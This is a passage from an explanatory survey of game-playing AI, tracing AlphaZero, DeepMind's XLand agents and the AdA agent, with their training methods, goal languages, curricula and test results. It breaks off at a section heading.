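# From single-game agents to general game agents: XLand, AdA, SIMA and their successors

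## Single-game champions and the ways an agent can be general

A general game agent is an AI system that can act in many games, or pursue many goals inside them, without retraining for each one. Researchers spent years building systems for single games before they pursued this aim. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) places a turning point in 2013, when a neural network learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels alone. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. Other teams built systems for StarCraft II and Dota 2. All of these were specialist agents, each trained for a single game and a single measure of success. Since 2021 several laboratories have tried to build generalist agents instead, beginning with DeepMind's XLand project, whose agents took written goals in a huge family of generated games.

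The newer agents differ so much that calling them all "general" leaves out most of what matters about them. It helps to examine one specialist agent first.

### How AlphaZero learned

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It learned through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which actions that lead to reward become more likely. The main alternative, behavioural cloning, trains a network to reproduce the actions that recorded players took. AlphaZero used no human games and started from random play and the rules.

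In all of these systems, the policy is the learned function that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. The reward is a number that scores what happened, and an episode is one run from a starting position to an end. Training aims to find the policy that earns the highest average total reward per episode. For AlphaZero, an episode is one game, and the only reward comes at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, and −1 for a loss.

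At the centre sits a neural network that takes a board position and produces two things: a list of move probabilities, **p**, and a single number, v, which forecasts the result. AlphaZero does not play straight from **p**. In training it first ran 800 simulated continuations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rated highly and that the search had so far tried little. This search produced a second, better list of move probabilities, **π**. The program picked its move from **π**, and it did so for both sides, since it was playing against itself. At the end of the game the rules supplied the true result, z. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce this quantity:

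l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term grows when the network forecasts the result badly, the second grows when its first guesses at a move differ from what the search found, and the third keeps the weights small. The adjusted network then plays the next games, so the search starts from better guesses and produces better lists to learn from. Silver and colleagues repeated the adjustment 700,000 times for each game.

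The chess player trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The shogi player trained for 12 hours and beat the champion program Elmo in 90 of 100 games, with eight losses. The Go player trained for 34 hours and won 60 of 100 games against an earlier DeepMind program that had trained for three days.

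### What the champion cannot do

The paper's title calls the algorithm general, which is fair because the same network design and nearly the same settings worked for all three games. The trained players were not general, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The 44 million games of chess therefore contributed nothing to the shogi player.

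The chess network also could not play Go, because it cannot take a Go position as input and has no output for placing a stone. It reads a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, and chooses among 4,672 encoded moves, while the Go network reads 17 grids, each 19 by 19, and chooses among 362 moves.

Changing the goal is a subtler problem, and a DeepMind study of chess variants includes a clear example. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained the system on nine altered versions of chess to find out which would make good games. One version changes only the scoring. A player who stalemates the opponent, leaving them with no legal move although their king is not under attack, wins instead of drawing. A human player could learn this rule from one sentence, but AlphaZero has no way to take such a sentence as input. The team trained a new player from scratch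 for a million steps, as it did for each of the other eight versions.

That choice does not prove that a shorter approach would have failed. AlphaZero's search uses the rules directly, so a version trained under the old scoring would presumably still find a winning stalemate within reach of its search once the scoring changed. But its network would continue to rate such endings as draws, because they counted as draws in every game it trained on.

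DeepMind later described the limit in much the same terms when it announced XLand in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). It acknowledged that neither AlphaZero nor the well-known systems for Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2 could learn another game or task without repeating the whole training process.

### Five questions behind the word "general"

Agents are usually labelled *narrow* or *general*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that these two labels are too coarse. Their paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), uses five levels of generality instead. An agent at the lowest level, such as AlphaGo, has mastered one task but cannot transfer that skill even to closely related tasks. An agent at the highest level can do the entire range of human cognitive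 work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the complexity of an agent's goals separately from its generality. They place a Waymo self-driving car above ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity but below it on generality.

These levels are still too coarse for game agents. An agent that follows a thousand different commands in one game could be at the same level as an agent that plays many similar games, each for the highest score, though the two have little in common. Five questions distinguish such cases.

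1. How many games can one trained system play? The thing to count is trained systems, since AlphaZero's algorithm covers three games and each of its players covers one. The count also depends on what passes for a separate game. The nine altered versions of chess are nine games by the rulebook, but they share a board, a set of pieces and most of their rules.

2. Who states the goal, and in what form? AlphaZero's developers stated it once, before training, in the scoring rule. A goal-conditioned agent receives its goal as an input. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) sets out the usual form: the policy becomes a function π : S × G → A, which takes the current state and the current goal and returns an action, and every goal g has its own reward function. The goal can be a target position, a picture of the desired outcome or a sentence. The form limits what anyone can ask for. Coordinates can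 name only places, while a sentence can name almost anything, including things the agent has no idea how to do.

3. Who or what judges success? In chess the rules settle it, exactly and at no cost. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair: a compact description, and a function that measures progress towards it. The second half can be much harder to write than the first. "Build a nice camp" takes seconds to type, and no line of code in an ordinary game checks for it.

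4. What did the developers hold out for the test? Held-out material is whatever they keep out of training and use only for testing. AlphaZero's matches held out the opponents, since it had practised only against itself, but the game was the one it had trained on.

5. How long does the agent pursue one goal? AlphaZero pursues a win until the game ends, and then the board resets. Some agents hold a goal for much less time than that: the instructions that Google DeepMind gave SIMA, its 2024 agent for commercial video games, called for about ten seconds of play. Breadth is no guide to duration. An agent may follow hundreds of instructions and be unable to keep to any of them for an hour.

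### New tasks and new games

The fourth question needs more care than the others, because developers use "unseen" for tests of very different difficulty.

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers rarely used held-out tests. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that popular benchmarks such as Atari score an agent on exactly the environment it trained in. Agents that did well on these benchmarks often did badly when the environment changed slightly or the game started from an unfamiliar random seed. Newer benchmarks separate the training and test environments. In Procgen, a set of games whose levels a program generates, the standard procedure is to train an agent on 200 levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels. This tests whether the agent can handle new levels of a familiar game,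 but not whether it can play a new game.

Suppose an agent trains in one game with coloured blocks, where its instructions include "put the red cube on the blue floor" and "put the yellow ball on the green floor". Then "put the red cube on the green floor" is a held-out task. The combination is new, but the agent has already carried the red cube, walked on the green floor and learned the controls. A spaceship game that the agent has never played, where it is told to land beside the red rock, is a held-out game. The pictures, the controls and the effects of each action are all different, and the agent may be able to reuse little beyond its understanding of the word "red".

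XLand and SIMA tested different kinds of generality. DeepMind tested its XLand agents on games and worlds that training had not included, but all of them came from the same simulator. Google DeepMind's *A generalist AI agent for 3D virtual environments* (2024) describes a harder test for SIMA, in which the team trained an agent on all of its games but one and tested it on the one left out.

What the agent may do once the test begins also matters. An attempt is zero-shot if the agent has had no practice on the task. Its weights stay fixed, but it can still improve during the attempt if its policy uses the history of its observations and actions, not just the latest image. This is called in-context adaptation. A zero-shot score from the first seconds of play and a score after ten minutes of trial and error measure different abilities, even without retraining.

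Scores on held-out material can also make an agent look better than it is. One common measure is the gap between training and test performance, where a small gap suggests that the agent generalises well. But an agent that does no better than chance in both has a gap of zero, so Kirk and colleagues advise reading the gap only alongside the test score.

### Accepting a goal and having one

An agent that accepts any goal does not necessarily generate its own. In ordinary goal-conditioned training, an experimenter sets the goals and supplies the reward function for each. Colas and colleagues use the term *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals.

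Autotelic goals can still be brief. An agent might set itself the target of stacking two blocks, practise until it can, and then move on to another target, because the aim is to build a repertoire of skills. A lasting goal would be one that the agent also carries from session to session and acts on when nobody has asked it for anything.

AlphaZero is hard to classify here. Its network was trained only to win, and users cannot give it another goal, so in one sense its goal is more firmly fixed than that of any agent that waits for instructions. But that goal ends with each game and does not extend beyond it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly note that AlphaGo cannot generate goals outside Go. A goal-conditioned agent, by contrast, can take on any goal within the range of its training, and in the scheme of *Hindsight Experience Replay* it keeps each goal for exactly one episode.

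The ability to accept a wide range of goals is not evidence that an agent has goals of its own, but it does make them easier to add. Colas and colleagues note that developers can often take an agent that receives its goals from outside and make it autotelic, or able to set its own goals, by building the goal generator into it. The skills the agent uses to follow other people's instructions would work just as well for instructions it produces itself.

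In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI can consist of many systems that each perform a task as a service, without needing a single general agent that pursues its own goals. Sotala (2020) summarises a service as something that delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. This definition includes reinforcement-learning agents that work in episodes, such as AlphaZero. If Drexler's view is right, agents that take arbitrary goals in arbitrary games should either be replaceable by bounded systems or be bounded services themselves.

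## XLand: one agent trained on hundreds of thousands of generated games

An agent that accepts goals, which AlphaZero could not do, has to practise on many of them, and each attempt has to be scored. DeepMind built XLand for this purpose, a simulator that generates small three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand and the agents DeepMind trained there without any recordings of human play.

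### Worlds, games and co-players

Every XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world sets the initial layout of a walled area, including floors at several heights, ramps between them, loose objects such as cubes and spheres, and starting positions for up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object in place for five seconds, and the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds, then returns it to where it began. The game gives every player a goal. The co-players are the policies that control every player except the agent in training.

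Changing any of these can change the best way to play. Stooke and colleagues give the example of an agent whose goal is to hold either a purple sphere or a yellow one. In an open room, the agent should walk to the nearer sphere. If a co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags the agent on sight, the agent may have to hide or tag first.

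The agent receives a small first-person image, a few readings about its own movement and any object it is carrying, and its own goal. It does not observe the other players' goals or its own reward. An episode lasts 900 steps, which is two minutes at normal speed.

A goal in XLand is a true-or-false formula built from predicates, which are statements about the current state of the world such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". Predicates use four relations, which are near (within one metre), on (touching a floor), see and hold. Applied to nine objects, two players and five floor colours, these relations give 212 predicates. A goal can also require that a predicate be false. Predicates joined by "and" make up an option, and options joined by "or" make up a goal. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent) and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)).

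There are more than 10¹⁸ possible goals with three options of three predicates each, and pairs of such goals yield more than 10³⁷ two-player games. All of these games are only about where a few coloured objects and players are, and who is looking at or holding what. The network receives a goal as numerical codes for the predicates and a grid of 1s, 0s and −1s that marks each one as required, irrelevant or forbidden, although DeepMind's announcement described the goal as text. The agent cannot read English, and a request like "build a nice camp" cannot be expressed in its goal language.

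### Capture the Flag as a formula

In Capture the Flag, each side tries to bring the other side's flag home while keeping its own. The XLand version uses cubes as flags. The red player's base is the grey floor and its cube is black, while its opponent, the blue player, has a blue floor and a purple cube. Each player wants both cubes on its own floor:

Red: on(purple cube, grey floor) ∧ on(black cube, grey floor)

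Blue: on(purple cube, blue floor) ∧ on(black cube, blue floor)

The symbol ∧ means "and". At every step the simulator gives each predicate the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An option takes the lowest value among its predicates, so a single false predicate makes the whole option worth 0. A goal with several options takes the highest value among them. Both goals here have only one option, which gives these rewards:

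| Purple cube | Black cube | Red's reward | Blue's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| on the blue floor | on the grey floor | 0 | 0 |
| in the air, carried by red | on the grey floor | 0 | 0 |
| on the grey floor | on the grey floor | 1 | 0 |
| on the blue floor | in the air, carried by blue | 0 | 0 |
| on the blue floor | on the blue floor | 0 | 1 |

Unlike AlphaZero, an XLand player can earn reward at every step. Suppose red gets both cubes home at step 300 and blue takes one back at step 420. Red has then earned 120 points for 16 seconds of possession, and it earns nothing more until it recovers the cube. A player therefore earns more reward by fetching the cube quickly and guarding it afterwards. In a match that Stooke and colleagues illustrate, a red agent that had never played Capture the Flag in training brought the purple cube home and began to earn reward, but its opponent soon tagged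 it and took the cube back.

### Why an average score misleads

Average reward is a poor summary of an agent's ability across millions of different tasks, because the tasks differ enormously in how much reward they offer. An agent told to stay where it starts can earn close to 900 points by doing nothing, while a perfect player in a hard competitive game might earn 50.

Average score can favour an agent that fails most of its tasks. Suppose two of ten tasks have a best achievable score of 800 and the other eight have a best achievable score of 50. Agent A scores 800 on each of the first two and zero on the rest, for an average of 160. Agent B scores 400 on each of the first two and 40 on each of the rest, for an average of 112. Ranking agents by their worst task would not help either, because some generated tasks are impossible and every agent scores zero on them.

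Stooke and colleagues therefore divided each score by an estimate of the best achievable one. Nobody knows the true maximum for a generated game, so they used the score that the best mixture of already trained agents could guarantee against any available co-players. (In game theory, this is the value of the game at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) They then calculated the 0th to 50th percentiles of each agent's normalised scores. An agent's 10th percentile is the score it reaches or exceeds on about 90% of the games.

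One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as well at every one of these 51 percentiles and better at one or more. In the example, A scores zero at every percentile up to its median, while B never falls below 50% and has a median of 80%, so B is better. The comparison deliberately ignores scores above the median so that excelling at a minority of tasks can't make up for failing at the rest. Two agents can't be ranked if one is stronger at low percentiles and the other is stronger near the median.

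The team also tracked participation, the percentage of tasks in which an agent earns any reward. The threshold is very low, since a single rewarded step out of 900, little more than a tenth of a second, is enough.

### How the agents trained

One part of the agent's network processes the images and keeps a running memory of the episode without access to the goal. Another part uses the goal to pick out what matters from that memory. It does this for the whole goal and for each of its options separately, and each time it forecasts how much reward the agent would earn by pursuing only that goal or option until the end of the episode. If an option has a higher forecast than the whole goal, the network shifts towards acting on that option.

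The goal "A or B" can never be worth less than A alone, because any behaviour that earns reward for A also earns it for "A or B". If the agent forecasts more reward for A than for "A or B", its forecasts are inconsistent and it may be missing a good opportunity. In one test the agent had three options and at first favoured putting a black pyramid on an orange floor. After about two and a half seconds a yellow sphere came into view, the forecast for placing the pyramid near that sphere rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid there instead. This was in a sense a change of mind, but the designers had built the comparison of options into the network, so the agent did not have to discover it.

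The choice of practice tasks mattered even more than the network. Reinforcement learning needs some variation in reward to learn from, and a beginner facing a hard XLand goal earns zero however it moves. DeepMind used an automatic curriculum, a procedure that keeps choosing training tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. Later projects have had language models propose the tasks, but XLand's generator simply sampled worlds, games and co-players and left the selection to a filter. For each candidate task, the agent played ten trial episodes and a control policy that pressed buttons at random played another ten. The task had to meet three conditions:

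1. The agent rarely gets a high score. With one possible setting, the filter rejects any task on which the agent exceeds 450 points in even one of its ten trials.
2. The agent reliably beats random play. It might, for instance, have to finish at least two points ahead in all ten trials. This removes tasks that are still too hard to teach it anything.
3. Random play scores badly, say below five points on average.

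The right thresholds change as an agent improves, so DeepMind adjusted them through population-based training, in which several agents trained in parallel, each with its own thresholds. Every 100 million steps, the procedure looked for a pair in which one agent matched or beat the other at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles and had a combined score more than 1% higher. It then replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and randomly altered some of the copied thresholds. The training tasks shifted over time, without a preset schedule, towards stronger opponents, more competitive games and goals that needed more changes to the world.

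DeepMind repeated this process for five generations. Each new generation started with fresh networks, and for the first four billion steps training also pushed them to copy the actions of the previous generation's best agent. This imitation applied only when the new agent was not already earning reward, so it mostly taught the agent how to reach a goal. After those four billion steps, the new agents learned from reward alone. The best agents from earlier generations remained as co-players, which gave later generations better opponents.

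DeepMind rewarded the first two generations of agents for making the goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. The ordinary reward, by contrast, gives an agent that happens to be in a rewarding state a good reason to do nothing, since any move might end that state. The early agents learned to interact with everything but not to hold on to a success. By the end of the second generation they earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but their 10th percentile score was only 23%. Later generations went back to the ordinary reward, and the final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, scoring 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against a fixed group of earlier agents, not human players.

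Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. In a run modelled on the third generation, removing population-based training lowered the best agent's 10th percentile score by about 20%. Also replacing the goal-attentive network with a simpler one lowered it by roughly another 30%, and removing the task filter lowered it by about 65%. Early in training, an agent without the filter and without the make-it-true, make-it-false reward learned nothing useful. Training in generations also helped, as the fifth generation overtook the fourth even when the fourth kept training for just as long.

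### What the final agents could do

According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks and 200 billion steps. That is roughly 850 years of play at normal speed. These games are still a tiny fraction of those XLand can generate.

The main test set had 11,746 tasks. The training generator rejected any game or world in this set, including games that differed from a test game only in the colours of the objects. The test tasks still used the same controls, physics, objects and four relations as training.

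The final agent earned no reward on about 5% of these tasks. Nearly all of the failed tasks required it to make the co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics bug had put the target out of reach. Stooke and colleagues judged that a human could not solve them either. Excluding them raises participation to 100%.

The agent's perfect record on the solvable test tasks hardly measures its ability to manipulate another player, because the tasks that required this were removed. DeepMind also wrote 42 tasks by hand, and three of them require something similar but can be solved. In two of these, the co-player follows the agent around, so the agent only has to walk to the right floor. In the third, the agent has to herd the co-player towards some objects. The agent never scored in any of the three.

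The agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 hand-written tasks and averaged 585 points across all of them. The successes included Hide and Seek, Capture the Flag, King of the Hill and a task where it had to stop a ball from rolling down a slope. It scored nothing in the three co-player tasks and three others: one where it could see a cube but had no direct path to it, one that required using objects to climb to a higher floor, and one with a wide gap in the floor. XLand's training worlds never contain places that a player cannot get out of, and in the gap task the agent walked into the chasm and stayed there until the episode ended.

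Short additional training fixed some of this. The team trained the finished agent on single hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, which took about 30 minutes of computing. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the theoretical maximum of 900 points, while new agents given the same amount of training averaged 9% and usually earned nothing. The agent also learned to lead the follower to the right floor in the easier of those two tasks. Its earlier broad training had clearly transferred. However, this fine-tuning changes the network's weights for one particular task, which a generalist agent is supposed to make unnecessary.

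Stooke and colleagues also tested the agent on 500 simple tasks in which the goal changed partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent did almost as well on the new goal as it did after a fresh start. So it pursues whatever goal it is currently given, with little trace of the previous one. This and the two-minute episodes make the XLand agent close to a bounded service in Drexler's sense, even though it accepts more goals than anyone could list.

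### General skill or lucky fiddling?

Readers on AI forums argued in 2021 about how impressive these results were, which depends largely on how the agent met its goals. Many XLand goals require a simple arrangement of a few objects. The agent has two minutes, and it counts as participating if it earns a reward on even one step. An agent that keeps moving objects around will meet quite a few goals by accident.

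In one of DeepMind's own examples, the agent had to place a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but not near each other. The solution is a straight line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and kept rearranging them until, after about 50 seconds, it stumbled on an arrangement that worked. In another test, it had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It threw objects about until a slab happened to land against the edge, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. The agent never scored in six hand-written tasks, one of which has almost the same description, so this skill was not dependable. DeepMind said in its announcement that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occurred consistently.

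The best reply is that the agent cannot see its reward. If it could, it might shuffle objects until the reward rose and then stop, without understanding the goal. Instead, it had to recognise success from the images alone, and in the cube puzzle it stopped shuffling once the arrangement was right. As further evidence, Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was currently in a rewarding state. Their balanced accuracy was at least 80%, where guessing would give 50%.

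This is a real ability, but DeepMind trained it quite directly. Alongside reinforcement learning, the network was trained to predict whether each predicate in its goal was true, using correct answers from the simulator. That works because XLand has only 212 predicates and its software can check every one. It would be much harder with goals in ordinary language.

Luck is also an unlikely explanation for the results in competitive games, where an opponent keeps undoing the agent's progress. When the task was to keep a ball from the bottom of a slope without holding it, the fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the ball and dropped it, collecting reward during each fall. The fifth-generation agent threw the ball up the slope, blocked it with its body and often pinned it against the wall for the rest of the episode. In Hide and Seek, DeepMind matched 13 successive snapshots of the final agent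 against one another, and the later ones were better at both hiding and seeking. None of them had trained on Hide and Seek or against the other snapshots, so the improvement must have come from practice on other games.

Trying things until something works is arguably a useful general skill too, but the agent applied it narrowly, experimenting with objects but not with other players. It could have solved the follower tasks by moving around and noticing that the co-player came along, but Stooke and colleagues report that it did not do this. The evidence supports a reading between the two: the agent moved competently and recognized success well, but did a lot of undirected search whenever the solution took more than a few steps.

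Some critics were more concerned about the goal language. Most of what people want from an AI system cannot be written as a short formula about coloured objects, and extending XLand's method to the real world would require a far richer language and a simulator able to check whether goals written in it had been met. XLand's agent also never has to work out the rules of a game for itself, because the formula specifies exactly which states earn reward. DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to learn rules it was not given.

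## AdA: learning a new game's hidden rules within minutes

Because objects in the first XLand behaved the same way in every game, a well-trained agent could plausibly succeed at a new game on its first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's XLand 2.0, where first attempts often fail because each game can have its own rules about what happens when objects meet. The paper also introduced AdA (short for Adaptive Agent), which has to discover those rules by experiment. It gets a few short attempts at each game, and its weights stay fixed throughout.

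### Rules the agent cannot see

Bauer and colleagues call these laws production rules. Each has a condition, which is a predicate like those in XLand's goals, and a list of objects to create. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it vanish and the listed objects appear. One rule might be:

near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, black cube

Bringing the sphere within a metre of the cube replaces both with a purple cube and a new black cube. The list of new objects can also be empty, in which case the rule destroys the objects that triggered it.

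The goals became simpler in XLand 2.0. Each goal is a single predicate or its negation, with no "and" or "or", and it can't mention floors. Objects come in four shapes and three colours. The variety comes from the rules, which together with the goals give at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

To make a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and works backwards, adding one to four rules that must fire in sequence to create the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, along with up to ten distractor objects. It also adds dead ends, which are rules that use up objects and produce only distractors. Triggering a dead end can make the task unsolvable, so an agent that knocks everything together will often fail.

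The generator can hide these rules in three ways:

- It can hide a whole rule, so the agent knows only that a rule exists.
- It can hide an object, putting a numbered placeholder in its place in every rule.
- It can hide the relation, so the agent knows which objects matter but not whether they have to touch, for example, or only be near each other.

Partial hiding still gives a lot away. One version of a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears shows the player these two rules:

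touching(?1, ?2) → black cube

touching(?3, ?2) → nothing

Before moving, a player can work out that one pair of objects makes a black cube, another pair destroys itself, and the two pairs share an object. The player has to experiment to find out which objects these are.

When the rules are fully hidden, an agent can't tell from earlier practice alone what to do. Bauer and colleagues' project website describes four tasks DeepMind wrote that look identical at the start, with the same world, objects and number of hidden rules. A fixed plan that solves one will fail in another, because the hidden rules require different actions. In one task, the agent must bring together two objects of the same colour, while in another it must destroy a black sphere before making the goal object.

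In a third example, the world contains three spheres, and picking up the right one creates the goal object. The ten-second limit leaves time to reach only one sphere, so no player can have better than a one-in-three chance on the first attempt. A player that remembers its failures has a two-in-three chance of finding the right sphere by the second attempt and is certain to find it by the third, while a player with no memory has a one-in-three chance each time. In less restrictive tasks, an agent can experiment and succeed within the first attempt, and AdA often did.

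### Three attempts at one task

In the fully hidden version of Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. Two hidden rules apply: one pair of objects makes the cube and another pair disappears. The layout adds to the difficulty, because some drops are one-way and the player can't see far. Bauer and colleagues illustrate a run of three 20-second trials:

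1. AdA tries a combination and hits the dead end. The ingredients are gone, and it scores 0.
2. The world resets and the objects return, but AdA still has its memory of the first trial. It finds the combination that makes the cube, picks the cube up and scores 13.
3. AdA gathers the right objects more efficiently and scores 16. Reward builds up for as long as it holds the cube, so getting there sooner pays.

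AdA's average score on this task also rose with the number of trials, and by the eighth trial it was close to the score of a copy that had extra training on the test tasks.

### Learning to learn

DeepMind trained AdA with meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to get better at a task within an episode. Each training episode consists of one to six trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds depending on the task. The world returns to its starting state between trials, except for the direction the agent faces, but the agent's memory carries over until the episode ends.

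AdA learns at two speeds. Reinforcement learning slowly adjusts its weights over billions of training steps. An agent that uses its early trials well gets more reward in later ones, so training favours weights that make the network store what happened and act on it. This faster, in-context adaptation is the only learning left at test time, when the weights are fixed, and AdA's whole training procedure was designed to produce it.

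AdA also needs feedback on its performance. The first XLand agents never observed their own reward, but AdA receives its previous action and reward at every step, along with the time left and the number of trials remaining. Something must therefore score the agent while it works, as well as during training. A simulator does this automatically, but if code could not check a goal, the agent would need a judge every time it tried to learn a new task.

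Bauer and colleagues describe AdA's exploration as "hypothesis-driven". AdA does try different combinations and then return to what worked, but one of the team's tests suggests that it does not give up reward in the first trial to learn more for later ones. A player who knows that seven more trials are coming might do so, but AdA's first-trial score was almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. The team suggests that AdA's behavior may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training made the agent short-sighted. Training discounted future reward by 1% per step. At 7.5 steps a second, a reward one 20-second trial away counts for only about 22% of its value.

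### The parts of the training method

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a version of the network design behind modern language models. It stores activations from earlier steps and can use them later, reaching back about 1,800 steps, enough for six trials of the maximum length. The team compared it with two other networks of the same total size. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into one running summary, could not adapt in this world. Giving that network access to 64 stored states made up most of the difference, but the Transformer-XL still performed best.

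The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict what will happen over the next four steps as well as how to act now. Leaving out the weights on the terms and one extra term for the immediate action, training reduces this sum at each step t:

Σᵢ₌₀⁴ [ (r̂ᵢ − rₜ₊ᵢ)² + (v̂ᵢ − Gₜ₊ᵢ)² + KL(πₜ₊ᵢ ‖ π̂ᵢ) ]

For i steps ahead, the network predicts the reward r̂, the total reward still to come v̂, and the action probabilities π̂. The first two terms compare r̂ with the observed reward r, and v̂ with G, a better-informed estimate of the future total. KL measures how far π̂ is from π, an improved set of action probabilities that gives more weight to actions that seem better than average. Muesli gets π by reweighting the current policy, whereas AlphaZero got its improved probabilities from search.

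AdA also needed an automatic curriculum, and Bauer and colleagues tried two kinds.

No-op filtering extends the filter from the first XLand. It compares the agent with a control policy that does nothing, rather than one that acts at random, and it also rejects tasks on which the agent's scores hardly vary. A task can qualify even if the agent scores worse than the control policy. This makes sense because some tasks begin with the goal already met, so the agent can only lower its score by acting.

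Prioritised level replay keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks that still surprise the agent. It measures surprise as the error in the agent's reward forecast from one step to the next:

| reward received + 0.99 × new forecast − old forecast |

A newly sampled task enters the archive if the agent's average prediction error on it is higher than the lowest in the archive. Only errors in the last trial count, because an agent exploring unknown rules is bound to predict badly at first. If its predictions are still wrong in the last trial, it probably has more to learn. Both methods did far better than choosing tasks at random, and prioritised level replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials.

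The last component is distillation, in which a new agent learns partly by imitating an earlier one. DeepMind had already used it between generations of agents in the first XLand. For its first four billion steps, AdA imitated a teacher, a smaller agent whose Transformer had 23 million parameters (adjustable weights). Without a teacher, a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million, but with one it clearly did better. Distillation greatly improved even a student the same size as its teacher, for the same total amount of experience. The team suspects that networks form poor internal representations early in training, and that a new network with a teacher can avoid them.

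Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, one week for the teacher and four for the single-player AdA. AdA was still improving when training ended.

### Results on unseen tasks

The main test used 1,000 generated tasks whose combinations of goal and rules were absent from the training pool. The worlds also had new layouts, but the controls and kinds of object were familiar. Bauer and colleagues divided the reward from the last trial by the best reward of an AdA agent that had been trained further on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore matches that agent's best result, which may fall short of perfect play.

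AdA earned some reward on 88% of the tasks in its first trial. It scored above 0.8 on 40% of them with one trial and on 72% with thirteen, although it had never trained with more than six. Its 20th-percentile score across the tasks rose from 0.04 to 0.61. Its first attempts matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt didn't weaken them.

DeepMind trained another version of AdA partly on two-player tasks with a shared goal. During testing, two copies learned to divide the work and, in one task, to pass objects over a wall. They did much better together than one copy did with a partner that acted at random. This comparison may overstate the benefit of teamwork, because a random partner can get in the way or make the goal unreachable.

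### The comparison with human players

The claim that AdA learns at human speed rests on 30 single-player tasks that DeepMind wrote by hand and kept out of training. Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 people through an internal crowdsourcing pool and first gave them 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and the game's mechanics. Each person then played every test task in a single session of one, two, three, five or eight trials, because they would have remembered the task in a second session. Technical problems spoiled 3.4% of the 3,000 sessions, leaving an average of 19.3 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

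Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few. Absolute scores are harder to compare than rates of improvement, because people played over a network connection and some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The team therefore also rescaled the results for AdA and for humans separately. AdA's rescaled curve lay above the human one, but rescaling removes any overall difference in skill. People also saw a much sharper picture than AdA did, and they had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules before each trial.

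The two groups also failed at different things. AdA could solve the task Small Workstation when it could see all the rules, but the human players could not. The task involves combining eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking them off, and the team thinks it demanded too much fine control of a mouse and keyboard. The human players solved Spacer Tool, but AdA never did. In that task, two objects have to come together, but the player destroys them by lifting or touching them. People worked out that they could push them with a third object.

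### Demonstrations and the tasks AdA never solved

Bauer and colleagues also tested whether AdA could learn from a demonstration, which it had never seen in training. An expert agent controlled AdA's avatar for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened, and then AdA took over. On the median task, AdA did better than it did without a demonstration, but not as well as the expert.

In one navigation task, AdA had to reach a yellow cube by taking the path on the right, but it tended to explore only the left path for several trials and earned no reward. After a single human demonstration, it reliably took the one on the right.

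The benefit shrank as solutions became longer. AdA could usually repeat a solution that needed one or two production rules, but with three or more it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring. A demonstration of a long route could also exceed its memory.

A successful human demonstration didn't help AdA in Spacer Tool or Transform to Transport. In Transform to Transport, the player again can't lift or touch two objects that must come together, and has to turn one into something portable, carry it across and turn it back. Even the agent with extra training on these tasks failed at both. The team concludes that both tasks may be too far from anything in training, where needing to use one object to move another was extremely rare.

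These failures suggest that AdA learned to investigate the kinds of rule its generator commonly produces, rather than a method of investigation that works on any problem. In their conclusion, Bauer and colleagues list tool use among AdA's kinds of adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with its failure at Spacer Tool.

### What more scale bought

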